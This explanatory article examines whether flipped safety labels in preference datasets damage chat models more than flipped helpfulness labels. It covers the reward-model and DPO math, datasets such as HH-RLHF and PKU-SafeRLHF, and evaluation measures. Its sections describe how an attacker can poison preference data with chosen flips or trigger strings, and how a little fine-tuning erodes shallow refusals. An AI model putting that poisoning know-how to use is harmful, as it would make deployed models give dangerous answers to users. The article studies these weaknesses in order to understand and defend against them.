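# Flipped safety labels and flipped helpfulness labels in preference training: which do more damage?

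## Preference pairs, flipped labels and how damage is measured

Preference training steers a chat model toward some answers and away from others. It comes late in development, when the model already writes fluently and follows instructions. A model writes two answers to one prompt, a person or another AI system marks one as better, and training makes answers like that one more likely. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. Public datasets hold ten thousand to a few hundred thousand pairs.

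Some preference labels are flipped, meaning that the worse answer is marked as the better one. This can happen when an annotator clicks carelessly, a script swaps two columns, or somebody tampers with the data.

Developers collect labels on harm pairs, where the label marks the safer answer, and on helpfulness pairs, where it marks the more useful one. It is an open question whether flipping labels on harm pairs damages the finished model more than flipping the same number on helpfulness pairs. There are arguments that flipped safety labels do more damage, that they do no more damage than flipped helpfulness labels, and that the damage depends more on which pairs are flipped than on whether they concern harm or helpfulness.

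| | Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Correct label | After a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pair | A request for a singer's home address | Refuses, because sharing it would be illegal and unethical | Gives an address | A is better | B is better |
| Helpfulness pair | How to boil an egg so the yolk stays soft | Gives a time and a way to stop the cooking | Remarks that eggs are a popular breakfast | A is better | B is better |

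*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints the harm pair from real training data. The egg example is made up. In both rows, the flip changes which response the model is trained to prefer without changing the text.

### How a pair trains a model

Nearly all preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

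$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the answers, and $r(x,A)$ is a score for answer $A$ to that prompt. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability.

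In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a separate network, the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer labeled as the winner, $y_l$ is the answer labeled as the loser, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $\phi$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters. When the labels are correct, the difference inside the sigmoid is the margin, which is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score.

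A flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which reverses the sign of that difference. If the reward model has a margin of 2 on a pair, flipping the label raises the loss from about 0.13 to about 2.13. The increase always equals the margin, so a flip on a pair with a large margin produces a large error signal. On a near-tie, the flipped label produces a signal about as large as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction.

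Once the reward model exists, RLHF trains the chat model itself, which the field calls the policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, frozen before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they match. $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers that the reward model can still score accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring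 answers. The penalty also limits how far a reward model corrupted by flipped labels can move the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned around, that solution expresses the score through the policy, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in a comparison of two answers. What remains is a score that the policy itself supplies:

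$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting $s$ where the reward model's score used to stand gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average again runs over the dataset, and the other symbols mean what they did before. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss needs no divergence term because the comparison with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already includes the penalty. The parameter $\beta$ now sets how changes in probability convert into scores. To reach a margin of 2 at $\beta = 0.5$, training must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 55. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same margin takes a factor of nearly half a billion, so a small $\beta$ lets the same labels, including wrong ones, move the policy much further.

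DPO also gives each pair a weight, which grows as the policy more strongly favours the answer labelled worse. On clean data, this concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. But a flipped pair that the policy ranks correctly is scored as a bad mistake, so it receives close to the full weight. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for a simplified (log-linear) policy, flipping a label shifts that pair's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. For a full neural network, the shift is still exact but changes as the parameters change.

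### The datasets

Four families of data recur in the experiments, and they differ in whether they contain harm pairs at all.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the oldest of these datasets. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected its two parts separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, so anyone training a model to be harmless has to treat the other reply as the preferred one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons. Later batches, with answers from stronger models, added 52,000 and 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harm comparisons. Harm pairs therefore make up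 a little over a quarter of the dataset, and almost all of them compare answers from the weakest model in the project.

The provocation design also made harmful dialogues steadily worse, because the more harmful reply carried the conversation forward. As a result, many harm pairs probably offer a choice between two poor answers. Bai and colleagues later advised others against collecting data this way. An experiment that flips the labels in each part of HH-RLHF and compares the results therefore compares two collection methods as well as two subjects. The dataset is still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it and uses a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF for its safety experiments.

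PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, avoids the problem by labelling the same answers for both safety and helpfulness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 categories of harm, and 166,800 preferences, with answers from models of the Llama family. Its forerunner, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), shows why separate labels matter with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is fuller and better organised. The refusal wins on safety and the fuller answer wins on helpfulness, so flipping the safety label gives the same preference as the correct helpfulness label. On other pairs the two judgements agree, and some researchers keep only those. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking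 Alignment* (2025) draws on 83,400 entries with both labels and keeps 9,733 benign ones on which the two objectives are consistent.

The UltraFeedback dataset has no harm labels. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs.

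NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, labelled by human raters, also focus on usefulness. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer to 10,681 prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and told them to flag unsafe material. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has 40,476 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed potentially unsafe tasks before labelling began. Experiments on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer can show what flipped helpfulness labels do, but researchers need harm pairs from another source to test flipped safety labels.

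### Counting flips

Two rates describe the same set of flips. The overall flip rate is the flipped share of the whole dataset, and the local flip rate is the flipped share of one kind of pair. Take 10,000 pairs, of which 8,000 concern helpfulness and 2,000 concern harm, and flip 200 of them:

| Where the 200 flips fall | Overall rate | Local rate, harm | Local rate, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
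| Harm pairs only | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Helpfulness pairs only | 2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Anywhere, by chance (on average) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If an attacker or a faulty annotation batch flips labels only on harm pairs, a tenth of those pairs can be wrong while 98% of the labels in the whole dataset are correct. The effect is smaller in HH-RLHF, where 4,400 flips amount to 10% of the harm pairs or just under 4% of the helpfulness pairs.

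*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) uses the simplest definition of random flips, in which each pair's winner and loser are swapped independently with probability $p$. People err more often when two answers are close in quality, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) imitates this with a second kind of noise that makes a flip more likely as the gap between the answers shrinks. Both count as random here because nobody picks the pairs for their effect.

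With chosen flips, unlike random ones, somebody selects the pairs whose reversal will change the model most, or change it in a particular direction. Pairs differ in how much they affect the model, so a chosen set can have a larger effect than a random set of the same size, and we can infer little about one from results on the other.

An attacker can also add a fixed string, called a trigger, to the prompts of the flipped pairs so that the model learns the reversed preference only where the string appears. The model may then behave normally on ordinary prompts, so testing for this kind of damage means measuring both with and without the string.

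### Measuring the damage

The basic measure for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The test labels need to be clean, which is hard to arrange when people often disagree about the original labels. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so flipped labels can shrink that gap considerably before accuracy changes.

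The margin therefore serves as a second measure. Wang and colleagues, whose reward-model study is the source of the singer's address example, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair. The address pair averaged 9.16, which under Bradley-Terry means near-certainty. A helpfulness pair about planning a running routine, where each answer only asks a question back, averaged 0.0027. A third pair, on how to study for a test, averaged −5.86. All ten models had trained on its label but on average still scored the answers the other way round, and Wang and colleagues class it as mislabelled. However, the scale of margins varies from one reward model to the next, so a drop from 4 to 3 in one may not be the same loss as in another.

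Many studies report accuracy on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a public test made of prompts with one verified better answer and one worse. Its Chat section (358 items) serves as a proxy for helpfulness and its Safety section (740 items) as a proxy for harmlessness, but the two are not well matched. Many Chat items compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, and good reward models already score above 95% on them, so it takes a lot of label corruption to change the score noticeably. In Safety, the right choice is a refusal on 490 items, while on the other 250 the prompt only sounds dangerous and the right choice is to answer. A reward model that always favoured answering would still score 34%, and one that always favoured refusing would score 66%. If flipped harm labels push a model toward answering everything, its gain on the 250 items offsets part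 of its loss on the 490 in the overall score. At 90% accuracy the standard error is about 1.6 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety, so a gap of a point or two between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

A Safety score also reflects more than the harm pairs in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base on several datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2, which has no ratings for harm, scored 92.8% on Safety, while the one trained on HH-RLHF, which has tens of thousands of harm pairs, scored 81.2%. The HelpSteer2 model learned from numerical ratings rather than pairs, which complicates the comparison, but the gap is large enough to show that safety accuracy can come from sources other than harm pairs, so corrupting those pairs would not necessarily remove it.

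By 2025 RewardBench had become too easy for the strongest reward models, and Wang and colleagues, introducing HelpSteer3-Preference, called it no longer relevant for them. Its replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 items, 450 of them on safety. Each item asks for the one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. In each safety item, one answer declines and three comply. This removes the cancelling effect, but the test no longer detects a model that refuses too much. *RewardBench 2* also has no Chat section, so results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

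Reward-model scores are an intermediate product, and what users meet is the policy. There the usual measure is the win rate, which Gao and colleagues define as

$$w = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \mathbb{1}\big[r^*(x, y_{\text{policy}}) > r^*(x, y_{\text{start}})\big]$$

$X$ is the set of test prompts and $|X|$ is the number of prompts in it; $y_{\text{policy}}$ and $y_{\text{start}}$ are the answers of the trained policy and the starting model; $r^*$ is a trusted score; and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Human judges or a strong chat model often replace $r^*$. A win rate of 50% means that training produced no improvement the judge could detect.

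Safety also has an absolute measure, the harmful answer rate, which is the share of replies to a fixed set of risky prompts that judges flag as harmful. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, it fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds of training. A model that refuses every request would score zero, so the rate means little without a measure of helpfulness.

### The question, stated exactly

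Fix a dataset, a base model and a training method. Train once on the original labels, once with $k$ harm pairs flipped, and once with $k$ helpfulness pairs flipped. Write $S$ for a measure of safety and $H$ for a measure of helpfulness, with higher values better in both. The question is whether

$$S_{\text{original}} - S_{k\text{ harm flips}} \;>\; H_{\text{original}} - H_{k\text{ helpfulness flips}}$$

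and how large $k$ must be before either side moves noticeably.

The answer can depend on how the experiment is set up. Flipping equal numbers of safety and helpfulness labels corrupts a larger share of the scarcer kind. In HH-RLHF, the flip rate would be about 2.7 times as high among harm pairs as among helpfulness pairs. If safety then falls more than helpfulness, the scarcity of harm pairs may be the whole explanation, and a run that flips the same share of each kind would help to test this. Comparing the two kinds of damage also requires a common measure, such as accuracy on held-out pairs of similar difficulty, which the Chat and Safety scores do not provide.

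Flipping one kind of label can also affect what the model learns from the other. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Correct helpfulness labels can therefore have a similar effect to flipped harm labels, so a careful experiment reports both helpfulness and harmlessness after each kind of flip.

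These measurements can't establish whether a given fall in safety matters more than a fall in helpfulness. Suppose flipping some number of safety labels raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4%, and flipping the same number of helpfulness labels lowers the win rate from 70% to 60%. Helpfulness has fallen by more points, but a developer whose model answers questions about medicines or weapons may still consider the two extra harmful answers per hundred much worse, though a developer whose model writes spreadsheet formulas may not. That judgement depends on who uses the model and how a bad answer would affect them, regardless of which labels prove more robust to flipping.

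## The case that flipped safety labels do more damage

No author fully defends the claim that flipped safety labels do more damage than flipped helpfulness labels. The case for it combines experiments on poisoning small groups within a dataset, a measurement of which neurons safety training depends on, and studies of how refusals form and fail. Most of this research does not involve flipping preference labels. A further argument, about the consequences of a harmful answer, would hold even if training were equally sensitive to flips in both kinds of label.

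### Harm pairs are scarce

In a dataset of 5,000 harm pairs and 95,000 helpfulness pairs, flipping 1,000 labels gives an overall flip rate of 1%. If all the flips fall on harm pairs, 20% of the harm labels are wrong, compared with about 1% of the helpfulness labels if they all fall on helpfulness pairs.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows what this does in the simplest case, where a reward model gives every pair of one kind the same margin $m$. Let $q$ be the local flip rate for that kind. The average loss is

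$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(m)\;-\;q\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(m)=1-q$, or

$$m=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The best margin is about 4.6 with 1% of the labels flipped and 1.39 with a fifth flipped. The model still ranks the answers correctly in both cases, but the margin reaches zero when half the labels are wrong, and beyond that the model learns the reverse preference. Reversing half the harm pairs takes 2,500 flips, or 2.5% of the dataset, while reversing half the helpfulness pairs takes 47,500, or 47.5%.

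The calculation assumes that a model learns about harm only from harm pairs. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) make a similar assumption in a theorem about learners whose output for each group of examples depends only on that group's data. If $n$ training examples fall into $k$ groups, an attacker needs to add at most $n/k$ wrong examples to make such a learner's result differ from its result on clean data more than half the time. For 100,000 examples in 20 groups, that limit is 5,000. Adding 5,000 wrong examples to a group of 5,000 leaves half its labels wrong, as flipping 2,500 of the original labels would.

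They also tested the idea on ordinary classifiers. They sorted the data into clusters of similar examples and added wrongly labelled examples from one cluster to the training set. In an image classifier with 25,000 training images, adding about 180 such examples, roughly one for each correct example in the cluster, cut accuracy on the target cluster by 62 percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 1.3 points. On film reviews, the only text dataset they used, the same proportion of wrong examples lowered accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters by 13 points, and doubling the proportion lowered it by 30.

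Those averages cover only the worst-hit clusters, and no cluster fell to zero accuracy even when wrong examples outnumbered correct ones two to one. The damage also depended on how the clusters were defined. In a smaller image classifier, clusters based on the network's last layer lost about 33 points, compared with 19 for clusters based on the raw pixels. So a group seems to be most vulnerable when the model already treats it as distinct. Requests for dangerous help and prompts that share a trigger both plausibly meet that condition, and an attacker can use a trigger to create a rare group on purpose.

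But none of these clusters involved harm. If 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs were in Basque, or about tax law, they would be just as vulnerable. The argument from rarity therefore applies to any small group, and to safety only where harm pairs are scarce. In HH-RLHF, where they are much more common, reversing half the helpfulness pairs takes less than three times as many flips as reversing half the harm pairs. The flips also have to be concentrated on harm pairs, which takes an attacker or an error confined to one batch. A thousand random flips would hit only about 50 of the 5,000 harm pairs.

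The assumption that a model learns about harm only from harm pairs can also fail, as the HelpSteer2 reward model's high Safety score showed. Safety can be vulnerable even when safety pairs are common. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) lowered a reward model's safety accuracy by flipping the labels on a small, selected share of pairs in a dataset made up entirely of safety pairs.

Some evidence suggests that models learn less safety from preference training on rare kinds of harm, even before any labels are flipped. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions with their safety guardrails removed. The trained models still gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% in more common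 categories. If models learn rare categories poorly because they have few correct labels, flipping some of those labels should do more damage. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts. At that share, our 5,000 harm pairs would include 105 in this category, and 53 flips would reverse about half of them.

However, the rare categories may be harder, and Kumar and colleagues didn't flip any labels to test this. They also cut the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4% by presenting the same pairs from easy to hard and updating the reference model during training. How well a model learns a rare category therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of labels.

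### A few neurons carry much of the sensitivity

Safety might also be fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, report that perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounts for over 80% of the worst-case alignment loss. This is a preference loss, such as DPO's, on pairs labelled for safety, measured under the most damaging perturbation of a given size.

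To find these neurons, they first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity in the model's last layer and separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The probe supplies a direction $p$ in the space of possible activity. Each neuron, when active, adds its own vector $v_j$ to the activity passing through the network, so the score

$$s_j = |\langle v_j, p\rangle|$$

measures how strongly neuron $j$ pushes toward or away from safety. They ranked the neurons by this score, perturbed the parameters of the highest-ranked ones, and compared the rise in loss with that from perturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The random neurons contributed far less. Their training method, ShaPO, keeps the loss low under perturbations of the top 1%.

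This experiment changes parameters directly and leaves the labels alone. To connect it with flips, suppose that a set of flipped labels shifts the trained parameters by $\delta$. Near a minimum of the clean loss, the resulting rise is approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The neuron measurement suggests that the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't tell us whether flipped labels shift the parameters that way. Yang and colleagues argue that sharp curvature can amplify even minor noise in preference data, which would follow if $\delta$ had a large component along the sharp directions. Flipped harm pairs may well have that effect, since they concern the behaviour the probe detects, but this measurement doesn't establish it.

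ShaPO also lacks a comparison with helpfulness. Its probe detects safety and its loss is computed on safety pairs, so a small set of safety-related neurons was always likely to stand out. A helpfulness probe tested on helpfulness pairs might pick out an equally small set. ShaPO's separate label-flip test doesn't provide the comparison either, because it flips only safety labels.

Protecting the sensitive neurons also made little difference with plain DPO. On four safety benchmarks unlike the training data, one automated judge rated 28.8% of answers harmful without protection and 26.3% with the selected neurons protected. The rate was 28.6% with random neurons protected and 26.8% with all parameters protected. On prompts like those in training, selective protection left the rate slightly higher, at 27.3% against 26.6%. Protection should have helped more if these neurons were the main weak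 point in safety training. Of the four arguments, this one has the weakest connection to flipped labels.

### Refusals depend on their first few words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

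Qi and colleagues then tested base models, which had had no safety training, by supplying the first words of the reply. The Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time without a supplied opening, but 2.1% of the time when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by training it to start one. Qi and colleagues also found that, along harmful answers, the token probabilities of the base and chat models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

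A change this shallow is quick to undo. Further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised its harmful answer rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Flipped harm labels could act on the same weakness. When a harm pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer, the two usually differ from the first word, so a flipped label directly trains the model against the tokens that start the refusal. The further-training result overstates the danger, though, because all 100 of its examples taught the model to comply. In a preference dataset with a few flips, the correctly labelled harm pairs counteract the flipped ones.

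*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shallowness to the base model's existing ability to predict much of a refusal once it has begun, which leaves training little to correct. If a token has probability $p$, raising the model's internal score for it changes that probability at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The paper proves that if the model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the later predictions stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. In the paper's measurements, however, even the high probabilities for later tokens are only around 0.5. The bound then equals $C$ and guarantees no reduction, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why later gradients tend to be small than for predicting how small they are.

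Nothing in this explanation is specific to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration on early tokens to token-by-token training itself, whatever the alignment method. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that general preference data also carries much of its information early in each answer. When they trained reward models on only the first 40% of each answer in one dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.4%, compared with 75.9% for full answers. On another dataset, training on the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

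Still, 40% of an answer may be a hundred tokens or more, while three or four tokens can decide whether a model refuses. When *Shallow Preference Signals* kept only the first quarter of each answer, accuracy on the first dataset dropped to 69.9%. The signal for helpfulness may therefore be concentrated early in an answer but still spread over more tokens than the signal for refusal, which gives the argument some support.

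The strength of this argument also depends on how developers train refusals. As late as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described current safety alignment as shallow. In its own design, the model assesses the request before committing to a decision, and training changes the probabilities throughout that assessment. Kumar and colleagues found that even standard DPO affected more than the opening tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, it lowered the average log-probability of each token by 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Their easy-to-hard method lowered it by 9.0. A few flipped labels should be less likely to make a model trained this way unsafe, though they didn't test that.

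### Correct labels can also weaken refusals

DPO can reduce refusals even when every label is correct. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace this to what they call likelihood displacement. The DPO loss rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the better answer and the worse one, but it doesn't require the better answer to become more likely. Both can become less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair.

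Their simplest example has one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a single prompt. Averaged over ten such runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. To see why, let $W_z$ be the vector that the model uses to score the word $z$, and write $y^+$ for the preferred word and $y^-$ for the other. Apart from a term that is the same for every other word, the log-probability of $z$ grows in proportion to

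$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle .$$

"No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it, including the negation. The remaining direction can favour an unrelated word or an opposite one.

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in a public test set, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to pick the better one. The chat models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

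Pairs of similar answers caused the fall in refusals. Refusal rates rose when training used only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike in the model's internal representation. Flipping the label on a pair of refusals might make little difference, since the two answers would be just as similar. The experiment therefore shows that training can easily reduce refusals, but not that flipped labels cause the reduction. A fall in refusals after training on flipped harm labels is weak evidence against the flips unless refusals stay high in a second run on the original labels.

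Razin and colleagues come closest to stating a difference between safety and helpfulness. They note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement may often be benign there. They inferred this from DPO's record and didn't measure where the probability goes when the training pairs concern helpfulness. The inference makes sense, because when a good explanation of how to boil an egg loses probability, other good explanations can gain it, whereas some of the probability a refusal loses may go to an answer that complies.

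### A harmful answer may cost more

Even if flips changed safety and helpfulness equally, the damage could differ in cost. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1% of them risky. Flipping some number of harm labels raises the rate of harmful answers to risky requests by 2 percentage points, and flipping the same number of helpfulness labels raises the rate of useless answers to ordinary requests by 2 points. Count a useless answer as costing 1 unit and a harmful one as costing 1,000:

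| Labels flipped | Requests affected | Extra bad answers | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10,000 risky | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Helpfulness | 990,000 ordinary | 19,800 | 1 | 19,800 |

The harm flips cost about ten times as much, although both rates moved by the same amount. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If $s$ is the share of risky requests and both rates rise equally, harm flips cost more only when

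$$\frac{\text{cost of a harmful answer}}{\text{cost of a useless answer}} \;>\; \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The threshold is 99 when 1% of requests are risky and 9,999 when one in 10,000 is. The rarer risky requests are in use, the less the damage from flipped safety labels adds to the total, even though each flip does more damage when harm pairs are rare in the training data.

Treating every harmful answer as equally bad is also crude. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harm by severity from 0 to 3, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) trains reward models on those grades as a measure of safety. If flips mostly let through mild insults, the harm may stay below the threshold, but a few detailed answers about weapons could exceed it on their own. Unhelpful answers also vary in severity, and a wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than a rude joke.

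Some training schemes give safety strict priority. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses one as a baseline. If both answers are harmless, the scheme prefers the more helpful one, and otherwise it follows the harmlessness label. Under this rule, no gain in helpfulness can make up for choosing the more harmful answer. A developer who accepts the rule will therefore consider flipped harm labels more damaging, even if training turns out to be robust to them. A developer who would accept some harm in exchange for enough helpfulness still needs to know how much each kind of flip changes the model.

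## The case that safety labels withstand flips at least as well

When flips are random, correct labels outnumber them. If 1,000 annotators compare a refusal to give out a singer's address with an answer that gives it, and 300 of them click the wrong button, the other 700 still favour the refusal. The case for safety labels also rests on the claim that harm pairs tend to be clear, which would give their correct labels a larger majority. The majority argument is mathematically sound for random flips, but it is much less certain that harm pairs are clearer than helpfulness pairs.

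### How correct labels outvote flips

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels flipped at random, and take pairs so clear that every careful annotator would agree on them. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each correct label pushes the margin $m$ up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, and each flipped label pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The margin settles where the pushes balance:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

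This is the formula from the scarcity argument, applied to flips across the whole dataset. The ranking stays correct until half the labels are wrong, but the margin falls to 2.2 at 10% flips and 0.85 at 30%.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO's pair weights can amplify wrong labels, but this needn't reverse the ranking. At 10% flips and a margin of 2.2, each flipped label pushes with strength 0.9 and each correct one with 0.1. Since there are nine correct labels for every flipped one, the total pushes are equal. If the margin shrinks further, the correct labels together push harder than the flipped ones.

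Most pairs aren't unanimous. Suppose careful annotators choose the better answer with probability $p$. Liang and colleagues prove that the ideal DPO model trained on flipped data gives that answer the probability

$$p_\varepsilon = p+(1-2p)\,\varepsilon = \tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flips shrink a pair's distance from an even split by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, whether the pair is clear or close. At 30% flips, a pair whose labels favor the better answer 99% of the time drops to about 70%, and one at 60% drops to 54%. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows roughly as one over the square of that distance, so the close pair needs about 24 times as many as the clear one, with or without flips. Clear pairs tolerate more flips only because they start further from an even split.

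Clear pairs do lose their large margins, which close pairs never had. On clean data, a 99% pair has a margin of 4.6 and a 90% pair has a margin of 2.2. At 30% flips, those margins fall to 0.83 and 0.66, so a reward model can barely distinguish near-unanimous judgements from lopsided ones.

### From margins to answers

With DPO's score, a margin of $m$ means that the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of the better answer against the worse one by

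$$\exp\!\left(\frac{m}{\beta}\right)=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

| Random flips | Best margin | Odds multiplied by, at $\beta=0.5$ | Odds multiplied by, at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 9,801 | about $9\times10^{19}$ |
| 10% | 2.2 | 81 | about 3.5 billion |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 | about 4,800 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.25 | about 58 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to comply with a dangerous request as to refuse it. If 30% of the labels are flipped and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy is about 530 times as likely to refuse as to comply. With $\beta=0.5$, it is still 1.7 times as likely to comply as to refuse. The policy's scores rank the refusal higher in both cases because they measure change from the starting model. A policy can therefore rank every pair correctly and still be unsafe. RLHF gives the same odds if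 its reward model has the same margin.

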